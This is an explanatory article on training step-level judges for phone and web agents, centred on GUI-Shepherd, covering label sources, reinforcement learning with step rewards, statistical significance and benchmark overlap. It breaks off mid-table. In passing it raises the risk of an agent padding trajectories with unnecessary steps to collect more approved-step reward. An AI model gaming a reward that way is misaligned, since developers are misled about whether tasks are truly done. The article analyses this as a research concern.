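# Training step-level judges for AI agents with human scores and GPT-4o rationales

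## What a step-level judge is and where its training labels come from

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in an environment such as a phone, a web browser or a set of software tools. A step is one action together with what the agent saw before taking it, and a trajectory is all the steps of one attempt. A step-level judge is a model, often a fairly small one, that scores single steps. Researchers usually call it a process reward model (PRM) or, in much of the work on agents that operate screens, a critic.

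Suppose a user tells a phone agent to set an alarm for 11:00 AM. The agent opens the Clock app, taps the button for a new alarm, picks 11 for the hour and 00 for the minutes, taps PM and confirms. An outcome reward model is a model or rule that gives a whole trajectory one score based on how it ended. It scores this attempt as a failure because the alarm is set for 11:00 PM. A step-level judge scores each action in the attempt.

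| Step | Action | Outcome score | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the Clock app | | right |
| 2 | Tap "new alarm" | | right |
| 3 | Pick 11 for the hour | | right |
| 4 | Pick 00 for the minutes | | right |
| 5 | Tap PM | | wrong |
| 6 | Confirm | failure | wrong |

The outcome score is correct, but a developer learns little from it because it penalizes the four good steps as much as the tap that caused the failure. (The label in the last row depends on a convention. Confirming a finished alarm is normally sensible, but here it carries an earlier mistake forward, which the labelling instructions in *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) count as an error.) Outcome scores can also be too high. An agent that opens the Calculator by accident, returns to the home screen and then sets the alarm properly has succeeded, so training on the outcome rewards the detour too.

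Real trajectories mix correct and incorrect steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories of tool-using agents. Across four sets of tasks, between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful attempts were incorrect. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than half the steps were correct in the successful trajectories of an OpenAI agent browsing live websites. Part of that gap is probably due to different definitions of a correct step. The *WebSTAR* grader marked an action down whenever it could identify a better one, while Fan and colleagues gave their annotators a neutral label for steps that were reasonable but achieved little.

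### From mathematics to agents

Step-level judging developed in mathematics, where written solutions already come in steps. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions to school problems, which gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Supervising the steps hardly changed how often the final answer was right, but it reduced the share of correct answers that had a faulty step behind them, from 12.4% for a model rewarded only for final answers to 3.8% for a model trained with step scores. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the same approach on a far larger scale and released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels. When they used their judge to pick one solution out of 100 for recent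 science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. Later that year Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labels with ones based on how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from a given step. By 2025 researchers were applying both approaches to agents. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, estimated the value of steps automatically in shopping tasks and text games, and Chen and colleagues collected human scores for phone agents.

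### What a step-level judge is for

One use of a step-level judge is to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the actions that earned reward more likely. The judge gives a reward after each step, so the algorithm doesn't have to spread a single outcome score, given at the end, over every action in the trajectory. In *Math-Shepherd*, step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Outcome rewards raised it to 81.8%.

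The judge can also choose among candidates while the agent is working, which requires no further training of the agent. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Lightman and colleagues did this with whole solutions; for agents, the candidates are often single actions, such as three possible taps on the same screen. Xi and colleagues kept several promising partial trajectories at once, extending each and discarding the weakest. With their largest search budget, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 76.0 on a web-shopping test when the step-level judge guided the search and 57.0 when an outcome reward model did.

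A third use is to check a proposed action before the agent executes it. If the judge rejects the action, the agent proposes another. *Look Before You Leap* describes a judge built for this purpose and gives deletions and payments as examples of mistakes worth catching in advance. The gains can be modest. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that such a check raised one agent's score from 29.2% to 31.0% on a benchmark of desktop tasks. Because a judge cannot see the result of an action in advance, *VisCritic* (2026) recommends checking afterwards by default, when the judge can compare the real screens before and after the action, and letting the agent retry or backtrack. This works for a mistyped search term but is too late for a completed payment.

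The last use is filtering training data. Many developers train agents by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs, including any bad steps they contain. He and colleagues compared two training sets drawn from the same successful trajectories. Training on all 97,000 steps gave an average success rate of 29.9% over tasks on ten websites, while training only on the 46,000 steps that the grader had accepted gave 39.6%. The rejected steps stayed visible as context so that the agent could still see how a recovery begins. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) applies a similar rule to phone agents because successful runs still contain redundant or counterproductive steps.

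### Score and rationale

Training data for a judge can include scores and rationales. A score is the verdict on a step, such as right or wrong. A rationale is a written explanation that accompanies the score, for example that the agent had already chosen the hour and now needed to choose the minutes. A labeller is a person or model that supplies either one.

A step's score and its rationale can come from different labellers. In *GUI-Shepherd*, people gave the scores and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote the rationales. Wu and colleagues created the wrong actions themselves, so they did not need anyone to score them. They told GPT-4o what kind of error each action contained, asked it to explain the error, and discarded examples in which its verdict contradicted the label. Saying that GPT-4o "labelled" a dataset therefore doesn't specify whether it decided which actions were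 right or only explained existing labels.

A judge can work without rationales. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative judges, which map a step directly to a number, from generative judges, which write an assessment and then use it to score the step. Rationales matter most for generative judges, because they are the text these judges learn to write.

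### Where the scores come from

Scores come mainly from people, a strong model, rollouts or deliberately constructed errors. These sources differ in accuracy and price, and a judge learns the mistakes in whichever one its developers choose.

Human annotators are the oldest source of step labels and still the usual one for test sets, but labeling by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues required annotators to have a computing degree and a year's experience with language models, and to pass a test. They had two experts label every trajectory independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. The two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps before the discussion.

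A strong model can be prompted to do the job instead. He et al. gave OpenAI's o4-mini the task, the actions so far, recent screenshots and a close-up of the spot the agent was about to click. The model described the screen, reviewed the proposed action, generated three alternatives and then gave a score from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on o4-mini's scores so that later grading would not need the commercial model.

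Rollouts replace opinion with counting. Starting from the situation just after a step, a model continues the task N times, and the step's score depends on how many continuations succeed. *Math-Shepherd* defines two versions. If k of the N continuations reach the right answer, then

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

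Wang and colleagues used N = 8 and trained on the hard scores. In the alarm example, suppose that two of eight continuations switch to AM after the mistaken tap on PM. The soft score is then 0.25, but the hard score is 1, the same as for a perfect step. A rollout label therefore records whether the model generating the continuations can still succeed after that step, and a better model will recover from more bad steps.

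Rollouts also need a way to recognise success, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) counts as a limitation of the whole approach. They are also harder to run for agents. Continuing a mathematical solution only requires generating more text, but running eight continuations from step 5 of the alarm task requires eight phones in exactly the state that step 5 left, or one phone reset to that state eight times. Xi and colleagues found sampling on this scale too resource-intensive and instead estimated the value of each step from how the judge's own predictions changed along a single trajectory.

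Most public collections of agent trajectories are expert demonstrations with almost no mistakes, so developers can construct errors by altering the reference action, which is the action the expert took at that step. Wu and colleagues built about 150,000 wrong examples this way, alongside 160,000 right ones. They inserted typing before the click that activates a text field, moved clicks to the wrong button, and ended tasks too early or continued after they were complete. They also placed the agent on an unexpected screen and labeled every action except "back" as wrong, which is too strict when another action would also get the agent off that screen.

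The faulty step in such data is already known, but the manufactured errors may not resemble the ones agents make. *GAIA* (2026), which also concerns judges for screen-operating agents, argues that random click positions, actions borrowed from other tasks and early cut-offs are unlike agents' real mistakes, and that a judge trained on them fails to learn the distinctions that matter. Wu and colleagues partly answer this objection by modelling their errors on observed failures.

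Some recent work trains judges without step scores. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model label every step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is correct, and rewards it only for predicting correctly. Checking the steps properly helps the model predict the outcome, so its step labels also improve. With only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter judge beat prompted models as strong as Claude-4.7-Opus at finding errors. The test used mathematical problems, which are easier to judge than agents' work.

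### Why agent steps are harder to score

Xi and colleagues argue that actions lack the clear-cut correctness of a line of algebra, which either follows from the previous line or doesn't. The phone agent could have opened the Clock app from the home screen or through search, and a labeller who compares its choice with a single reference action may mark a good step as wrong. Some necessary steps also seem to lead away from the goal. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment.

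An action alone may not reveal whether it achieved anything. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore scores each step individually and also scores groups of steps that serve a common subgoal. A step earns a high reward only if both its own score and its group's score are high.

Mistakes in agent trajectories can also be temporary. Uesato and colleagues labelled everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling there. Neither rule suits the agent that opened the Calculator and then went back, because its later steps were fine. Fan and colleagues use a more forgiving rule, in which steps that depend on an error are wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. The correction itself counts as a good step.

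How easily an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the action. Xi and colleagues point out that the back button undoes a bad click at once, while Fan and colleagues stress that a mathematician can backtrack but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into three kinds. Reversible actions include ticking a box on a form nobody has submitted. Compensatable actions can be corrected afterward, as when a cancellation follows a wrong notification. Irreversible actions include completed financial settlements. A plain right-or-wrong score gives a stray tap and a wrong payment the same mark, so a judge meant to guard against irreversible actions needs either a finer scale or a separate rule for them.

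### Why GPT-4o still matters

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models have surpassed it. Developers now use newer models to judge trajectories. *SoftwareGym* (2026), for example, uses two GPT-5.5 judges, one for the outcome and one for the process, and keeps an attempt only when both scores are at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists February 17, 2026 as the shutdown date for one version of GPT-4o, chatgpt-4o-latest.

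GPT-4o's judgements have outlasted the model in the datasets it helped build. *WebWatcher* (2025) used GPT-4o to check a research agent's training trajectories step by step and discarded those with contradictions or unjustified tool calls, so GPT-4o helped determine which tool calls the agent learned from. In *WebSTAR*, GPT-4o judged which of some 21,000 trajectories had succeeded before o4-mini graded any steps. GPT-4o also wrote the rationales in *OS-Oracle*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. Anyone who trains on these datasets today inherits GPT-4o's blind spots, even if they use other models for everything else. Chen and colleagues found people more reliable than GPT-4o at scoring steps, but the size of that gap is weak evidence of how a model chosen now would compare with people.

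## The procedure from start to finish in GUI-Shepherd

Chen and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group, published *GUI-Shepherd* in September 2025. They trained a judge on human scores and GPT-4o's rationales, then used it both to train a phone agent and to pick the agent's actions. The agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that receives screenshots and outputs taps, scrolls and typed text.

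### Collecting and scoring 52,000 steps

Half of the 52,000 steps come from AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built at Google around an emulated phone. It has 116 task templates across 20 apps. A typical template asks the agent to add a contact, with a random seed setting the name and number each time. When the agent stops, a program inspects the phone's files, databases or settings to check whether the task succeeded. Chen and colleagues had agents attempt whole tasks there, so these 26,000 steps include situations that arise only late in an attempt.

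Emulated phones are slow, and 20 apps is a narrow range, so the other 26,000 steps start from AndroidControl, a collection of human demonstrations. It covers more than 13,000 tasks in 833 apps, according to *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025). Chen and colleagues took single screens from its training set and had an agent act once on each. This yields real agent mistakes on a wide variety of screens. But an expert reached every screen, so this half of the data provides little information about what to do after an earlier mistake.

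Ant Group's in-house data team scored the steps. An annotator saw the instruction, the screen and the proposed action, and marked whether the action helped or hindered completing the instruction, or chose "unsure". The researchers discarded every step marked "unsure", which keeps guesses out of the labels but also means the judge never trains on the cases where people hesitated. The final dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong steps.

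The researchers had GPT-4o write the rationales to save money. They also spot-checked the annotated data by hand but don't report how many examples they checked or corrected.

### Training the judge

The judge starts as a copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the same model as the agent. It receives an instruction $I$, a screenshot $s$ and an action $a$, and it answers True or False. Each of these words is a single token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning works without any change to the model's architecture. For a step with the human label $y$, training minimizes

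$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid I, s, a)$$

The loss is about 0.11 if the judge gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1, and a higher loss produces a larger correction to the model. In the version Chen and colleagues adopted, the judge writes a rationale before its verdict. They trained it on one server with Nvidia H20 chips for two passes over the data in batches of 32, or about 3,250 updates.

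The formula as written includes the current screen but no earlier steps. With that input, the judge can recognise a tap on the wrong switch, but it may miss the mistake when the agent picked the wrong file two screens ago and now faces a dialog that reads only "Delete?". A developer reusing this method should decide deliberately how much history to give the judge.

### Rewarding single steps during training

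The first use of the judge is in reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that alternates between collecting attempts and adjusting the agent. In each round the agent attempts eight different tasks on eight emulated phones, with a limit of 15 steps per attempt. (Eight more emulators stood by because the remote connections kept dropping.) The judge then scores every step, and step $t$ earns

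$$r_t = w_p \cdot R_{\text{PRM}}(I, s_t, a_t) + w_f \cdot R_{\text{format}}(a_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{PRM}}$ is the judge's verdict, $R_{\text{format}}$ penalizes output that the software cannot parse as an action, and $w_p$ and $w_f$ are weights. Chen and colleagues do not give the weights' values. The formula has no term for completing the task, so any rise in the success rate has to come from the agent taking more steps that the judge approves of.

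PPO doesn't use these rewards directly. It first asks whether a step turned out better or worse than expected, which requires a second model, the value model $V$, to predict how much reward is still to come from a given screen. Chen's team initialized this model with the judge's weights. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every step:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k \, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

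The term $\delta_t$ compares the reward for a step plus the value model's estimate after the step with its estimate before the step. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how much later values of $\delta$ count toward earlier steps.

The last three steps of the alarm task, in which the agent wrongly taps PM, show how this works. Suppose the judge gives 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, $\gamma$ is 1, and the value model normally predicts a reward of 0.8 for each remaining step. After the agent selects PM, the value model predicts only 0.2 for the last step.

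| Step | Judge's score | Expected reward before the step | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Pick 00 | 1 | 2.4 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| 5. Tap PM | 0 | 1.6 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| 6. Confirm | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda$ at 0, the tap that caused the failure gets the blame, and the good step before it gets a little credit. With $\lambda$ at 1, the good step gets almost as much blame as the bad one, and only averaging over many attempts will separate them. Low values depend on an accurate value model, so developers usually choose something in between. Scoring steps individually makes precise credit possible, but how precise it is during training depends on $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, and Chen and colleagues report neither.

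The last part of PPO turns advantages into changes in behavior. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the updated agent divided by its probability under the agent that collected the attempt. The algorithm maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability by much more than a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ in one round, so a few lucky attempts can't change the agent drastically.

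If every approved step earns a positive reward, an agent could learn to take unnecessary steps, because ten approved steps earn more than five. The annotators' scores reduce this risk to the extent that the annotators marked such steps as wrong. The study doesn't report the length of the agent's attempts before and after training, which would show whether this was enough.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained another agent with PPO and an outcome reward from AndroidWorld's own success check. This baseline is demanding because the check inspects the phone itself, while the judge can be wrong. They also adapted ARPO, an outcome-based method for desktop agents that samples eight attempts at one task and compares them.

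Two details complicate the comparison. First, it is unclear whether the outcome-trained agent's value model also started from the judge's weights. If it didn't, the step-trained agent had a second advantage besides its rewards. Second, agents were limited to 15 steps. Rawles and colleagues allow an agent roughly twice as many steps as human annotators needed, and for 15 of their templates the allowance is above 30. An agent limited to 15 steps would rarely finish those tasks, so its outcome reward would nearly always be zero and it would learn nothing from it, but it would still learn something from step rewards on the unfinished attempt. If such tasks were in the training mix, part of the benefit of step rewards may come from the step limit.

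### Choosing among three candidate actions

The second use is best-of-n selection over single actions, with n = 3. It leaves the agent's weights alone.

A True or False answer would often leave a tie, so Chen and colleagues rank the candidates by a logit, the raw number that a model assigns to a token before converting it into a probability. The score is the logit of the positive token, $L_{\text{pos}}$:

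$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_t} L_{\text{pos}}(I, s_t, a)$$

This differs slightly from choosing the action with the highest probability of being right according to the judge. That probability, computed over the two verdict tokens alone, is $1/(1+e^{L_{\text{neg}}-L_{\text{pos}}})$, so it also depends on the negative token's logit. Suppose one candidate has logits of 5 for positive and 6 for negative, and another has 4 and 1. The first has a 27% probability of being right and the second 95%, yet the formula picks the first. Ranking by the difference between the two logits avoids this problem and requires no extra model calls.

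The phone also executes the candidate with the highest score even if all three are wrong. A developer who wants the judge to stop a payment or a deletion has to add a score threshold.

### Results on AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld's original software needs direct access to the machine that runs the emulator, which Ant Group's computing cluster didn't allow, so Chen and colleagues rewrote the connection to the phone and all the success checks. They tested each task separately and confirmed that the untrained agent's score matched one that other developers had obtained. The rewrite makes comparisons with other papers a little uncertain, but every row below uses the same version.

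| Set-up | Success rate | Tasks out of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 32.8% | 38 |
| Trained with ARPO (outcome reward) | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained with PPO and outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained with PPO and step reward | 40.5% | 47 |
| Untrained, judge picks from three actions | 37.9% | 44 |

With step rewards, training helped the agent complete nine more tasks, compared with five more with outcome rewards. Letting the judge choose actions helped it complete six more without training the agent.

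The absolute numbers are old. People completed 80% of the tasks in Rawles and colleagues' test, and in October 2026 *Trace2World* listed 74.4% for Kimi-K3 and 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. A current agent would give a judge fewer mistakes to catch than one that fails two tasks in three, and those mistakes would probably be harder to catch.

### What a difference of nine tasks, or four, can show

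A success rate on 116 tasks is an estimate, and another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.379 \times 0.621}{116}} \approx 0.045$$

That standard error is 4.5 percentage points, or about five tasks, and it is between 4.4 and 4.6 points for the other rates in the table. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the best agent's interval runs from about 32% to 49%, which includes the untrained agent's 32.8%.

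A difference between two rates is noisier than either rate alone. If the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, or about 6.3 points here. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors. The 7.7-point gain from step rewards is 1.2 standard errors, the judge's 5.1-point gain from choosing actions is 0.8, and the 3.5-point lead of step rewards over outcome rewards is about 0.6.

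This is too harsh, because all the agents faced the same benchmark. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. Chen and colleagues don't publish results for each task, but in the most favorable case, the step-trained agent solved every task that the outcome-trained agent solved, plus four more. If the two agents were equally good, the probability that all four differences would favor the same agent is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 12.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. So even in the best case, this experiment cannot establish that step rewards beat outcome rewards, which is the main claim a reader would want from it.

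The gain over the untrained agent is more likely to be real. Nine new successes and no new failures would have a probability of 0.4% under the same assumption. But training usually also makes an agent fail some tasks it used to solve. If it gained 15 tasks and lost 6, the same net gain, the probability would be 8%.

Even these calculations assume that tasks are independent, which D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Tasks in the same app share menus and buttons, so an agent that misunderstands one screen tends to fail several of them. In AndroidWorld, the calendar, settings, note-taking and recipe apps account for 59 of the 116 tasks. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than 4.5 points.

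Rawles and colleagues measured the noise directly by running one agent with three different seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The seed changed only details such as which expense category the agent had to select, and some categories were off the edge of the screen. The 6.9-point spread is nearly as large as the whole gain from step rewards. *GUI-Shepherd* may show similar noise. When a judge trained on human scores chose the agent's actions, the agent reached 36.2%, or 42 tasks, in the comparison of labellers and 37.9% in the main results. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

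More runs would help a good deal. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question coding test, where comparing two models question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. For reinforcement learning, a developer should also repeat the training, because two runs with identical settings can produce different agents.

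### AndroidControl and the comparison with a perfect reward

AndroidControl gives more reliable numbers, although it tests an easier task. The agent is given a recorded screen and predicts one action, and a program compares the prediction with the reference action. Type match requires the right kind of action, such as a tap or a scroll. Exact match also requires the right place on the screen or the right text. In the "high" version the agent gets only the overall goal, while in the "low" version it also gets an instruction for the current step.

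| Set-up | High: type match | High: exact match | Low: type match | Low: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 77.4% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Trained with the judge's rewards | 79.6% | 64.5% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| Judge picks from five actions | 81.7% | 65.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, an algorithm that needs no value model. The agent proposes a group of eight actions for one screen, the judge gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm favors the actions that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the average is 0.75 and the two rejected actions become less likely. The agent learns nothing from a group in which the judge accepts all eight, because every score equals the average.

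According to *MobileRL* (2025), AndroidControl has 8,444 test samples. If Chen's team used all of them, the standard error of the 77.4% is about half a point, so the gains of 2.2 and 4.3 points in type match are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains nearly vanish in the "low" version, where the step instruction already tells the agent what to do. The judge apparently helps more with deciding what to do next than with finding the right button. Type match rose from 81.1% with three candidates to 81.7% with five, but was no higher with eight (81.7%) or sixteen (81.5%). It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the judge, since the agent reached 80.8% when it ranked three candidates by itself.

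Chen and colleagues also tested how close the judge's rewards come to perfect ones. On AndroidControl the reference action is known, so they trained one agent on rewards computed from it and another on the judge's rewards. Type match on the validation set rose from 77.5% to 79.6% with the reference rewards and to 79.3% with the judge's. They report that the judge's rewards produced 84.6% of the gain in type match that the reference rewards did, and 68.8% of the gain in exact match.

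These percentages are imprecise because the validation set is small. *MobileRL* reports 690 validation samples, so the reference-based reward gained about 14 correct predictions and the judge about 12. The standard error of a single rate is 1.6 points, which is most of either gain. The training also differed in length. The reference-based agent peaked after 200 updates, while the judge's result comes from update 375.

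The "perfect" reward checked the type of action and any typed text, but not where the agent tapped. An agent that tapped the wrong button still received full marks if a tap was the right type of action, which may be why exact match rose by only 0.9 points. A reward that also checked the position could well have given a higher upper bound.

### Half of the judge's data comes from the test environment

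The judge was trained on 26,000 steps from AndroidWorld, and the PPO agents were trained there too. The main results are also AndroidWorld success rates, but Chen and colleagues do not describe a split between training and test tasks.

The judge trained on at least some of the task types it was later tested on. The paper includes four training samples with their instructions: saving a track in the map app OsmAnd, moving a note in the app Markor, listing incomplete tasks due by a date, and copying a line of text to the clipboard. All four match templates in the task list that Rawles and colleagues published, and the third repeats an error in the original wording, "do I have still have to do". It is unclear from the paper whether the training data covered all 116 templates, or whether any training task had the same names, dates and starting state as a test task.

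A new seed doesn't always produce a different task. The twelve templates for switching Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and setting the brightness have no blanks to fill, so every seed produces exactly the same task. In other templates, the text changes but the route through the app stays largely the same. Judging that route is easier for a model trained on human approvals of each of its screens than judging an unfamiliar app would be.

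An agent can score well on some benchmarks by repeating memorized actions. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark whose tasks always start from the same state, and replayed the clicks with a script that took no input from the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. AndroidWorld falls between the two benchmarks because it varies the details of most tasks but keeps the same apps.

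Other papers separate training from testing in different ways. *Hi-Agent* (2025) trains on all 116 templates and tests on the same 116 with different seeds, so its reported overlap of 0% is true only of the filled-in details. *MobileRL* removes training tasks whose content and starting state match those of a test task. *CORE* (2026) keeps 35 of the 116 templates for testing. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) uses a stricter split. It first trains the agent on 12 apps and then tests it on five others, although the agent may adapt to those five on separate examples before the test. The looser splits are enough for a judge meant for one company's fixed set of apps, but if the judge will be used on apps nobody has labelled, only testing on new apps resembles how it will be used.

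The AndroidControl half of the data doesn't fill this gap. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* notes that almost none of AndroidWorld's apps appear in AndroidControl, and that only 0.2% of AndroidControl's training actions are long presses, which AndroidWorld tasks often need. Most of what the judge learned from human scores about AndroidWorld's apps must have come from the AndroidWorld half. Training a second judge on the AndroidControl half alone would test this by showing how much of the gain in AndroidWorld remains.

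The overlap also affects the comparison between step and outcome rewards. Both agents practised in AndroidWorld, but only the step-trained agent benefited from thousands of human verdicts on steps taken there, which it received through the judge. Part of its four-task lead may come from that extra information rather than from being rewarded at each step. Fine-tuning an agent directly on the 26,000 steps that people had marked as right would have been a useful baseline, because it uses the same labels without a judge.

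## Defining the score and collecting right and wrong steps

Chen and colleagues discarded every step that an annotator marked "unsure". Other researchers keep such steps and use a scale that accommodates them. Researchers choose the scale before collecting examples, because a step that counts as wrong on one scale may be acceptable on another.

### One step on four scales

Suppose the phone agent has opened the list of alarms and scrolls down instead of tapping "new alarm". The screen looks the same whether the agent is checking for an existing 11:00 AM alarm that only needs switching on or scrolling aimlessly.

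| Scale | What the labeller decides | Score for the scroll |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Whether the action helps | Either, depending on the labeller |
| Three values | Whether it helps, achieves little or does harm | 0 (achieves little) |
| Checklist | Which subgoals are complete | 0.33, the same as before the scroll |
| Preference | Which of two actions is better | Loses to tapping "new alarm", beats deleting an alarm |

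Wu and colleagues rate actions as right or wrong according to whether they contribute to completing the task. Two careful annotators could disagree about the scroll. Labeling only the clear cases is one way to avoid such disagreements. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* uses two test sets: CUAStepBench, which has a right-or-wrong label for every step, and CUARewardBench, which has labels only for key good and bad actions.

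Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, built a judge for web agents that scores progress on a checklist. For each of $L$ subgoals the judge answers "Yes", "No" or "In Progress", and the score uses the probabilities of those answers:

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

For example, a checklist might have three items: open the alarm list, enter 11:00 AM, and save the alarm. If the judge is certain of its answers, the scroll scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33, and tapping "new alarm" scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. The middle answer, "In Progress", is useful because most single actions don't finish a subgoal. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, allowing this answer increased how often it ranked the expert's action first among five, from 33.5% of steps to 40.7%.

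The checklist score measures how much of the task is done, so a pointless scroll near the end scores higher than a good first step. This isn't a problem when the judge compares actions on the same screen. A developer who wants to reward single steps during training should probably reward the change in the score instead.

Kim and colleagues also compared a five-point rating with three classes (helpful, neutral, not helpful), this time without a checklist. Their results are mixed, although they conclude that the finer scale is consistently better. GPT-4o ranked the expert's action first on 26% to 38% of steps with five points and on 12% to 20% with three classes. Another model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, did better with three classes on two of the four test sets. Random choice among five actions would succeed 20% of the time, so GPT-4o's low scores with three classes probably reflect frequent ties. A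 coarse scale makes it harder to rank candidate actions but matters less for rejecting a bad one.

Preferences avoid ties. In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge is given two candidate actions for the same web page, explains the difference and picks the better one. It therefore doesn't need scores that are comparable between, say, a booking site and a discussion forum. To choose among five candidates, the researchers run a knockout tournament, which takes four comparisons. Test sets can use the same format. Each item in WebPRMBench has one preferred action and four rejected ones, according to *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026). Wu and colleagues decided against preferences because the judge must pick a winner even if both actions are useless.

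### The neutral score and the steps after an error

Fan and colleagues define their three values for agents that call tools such as search engines and booking systems:

- **+1** means that the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool, reducing uncertainty or correcting an earlier mistake.
- **0** means that the step is reasonable but has little or no effect. Examples are a valid web address that returns an error, or a plan that repeats what the agent already knew.
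- **−1** means that the step is incorrect or harmful. The agent may have misread a tool's output, invented evidence or broken a policy.

The instructions for judge models settle some borderline cases. A reasonable tool call that times out gets 0, but repeating it without changing anything usually gets −1. A false statement can get 0 if nothing later relies on it. The judge should also use only the information available to the agent at that point, so a sensible search isn't marked as an error just because it found nothing.

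The neutral value is a fair score for exploratory steps, but it is hard to apply. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the results. The models that Fan and colleagues tested often labeled neutral steps correct, and had more trouble with them than with the other two kinds. Neutral steps are also uncommon, making up 2.6% to 10.2% of steps depending on the task set and whether the attempt succeeded. A developer therefore needs a large collection to get enough for training.

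Fan and colleagues' error-propagation rule also assigns −1 to later steps that depend on an uncorrected error. In one of their examples, an agent accepts a customer's claim without using a tool to check it. If the agent then issued a refund based on that claim, the refund would also be an error, even if the request was technically correct.

The rule can change which attempt a judge selects. In one ten-step attempt, the agent makes an error at step 3 and never corrects it, but the other nine steps look sensible. In another, seven steps are right and three are neutral. If each step is judged separately, the first attempt wins by nine positive steps to seven. Under the rule, only its first two steps count as positive, so it loses. But if the judge wrongly rejects step 3 of a flawless ten-step attempt, that attempt loses eight positive steps under the rule instead of one.

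Fan and colleagues tested the rule in best-of-8 selection on research questions from GAIA, a benchmark unrelated to the critic paper of the same name. The judge first kept the attempts it predicted were successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 53, so the test probably had 53 tasks.

| Judge | With the rule | Without the rule | Effect of the rule |
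|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | 7 more tasks |
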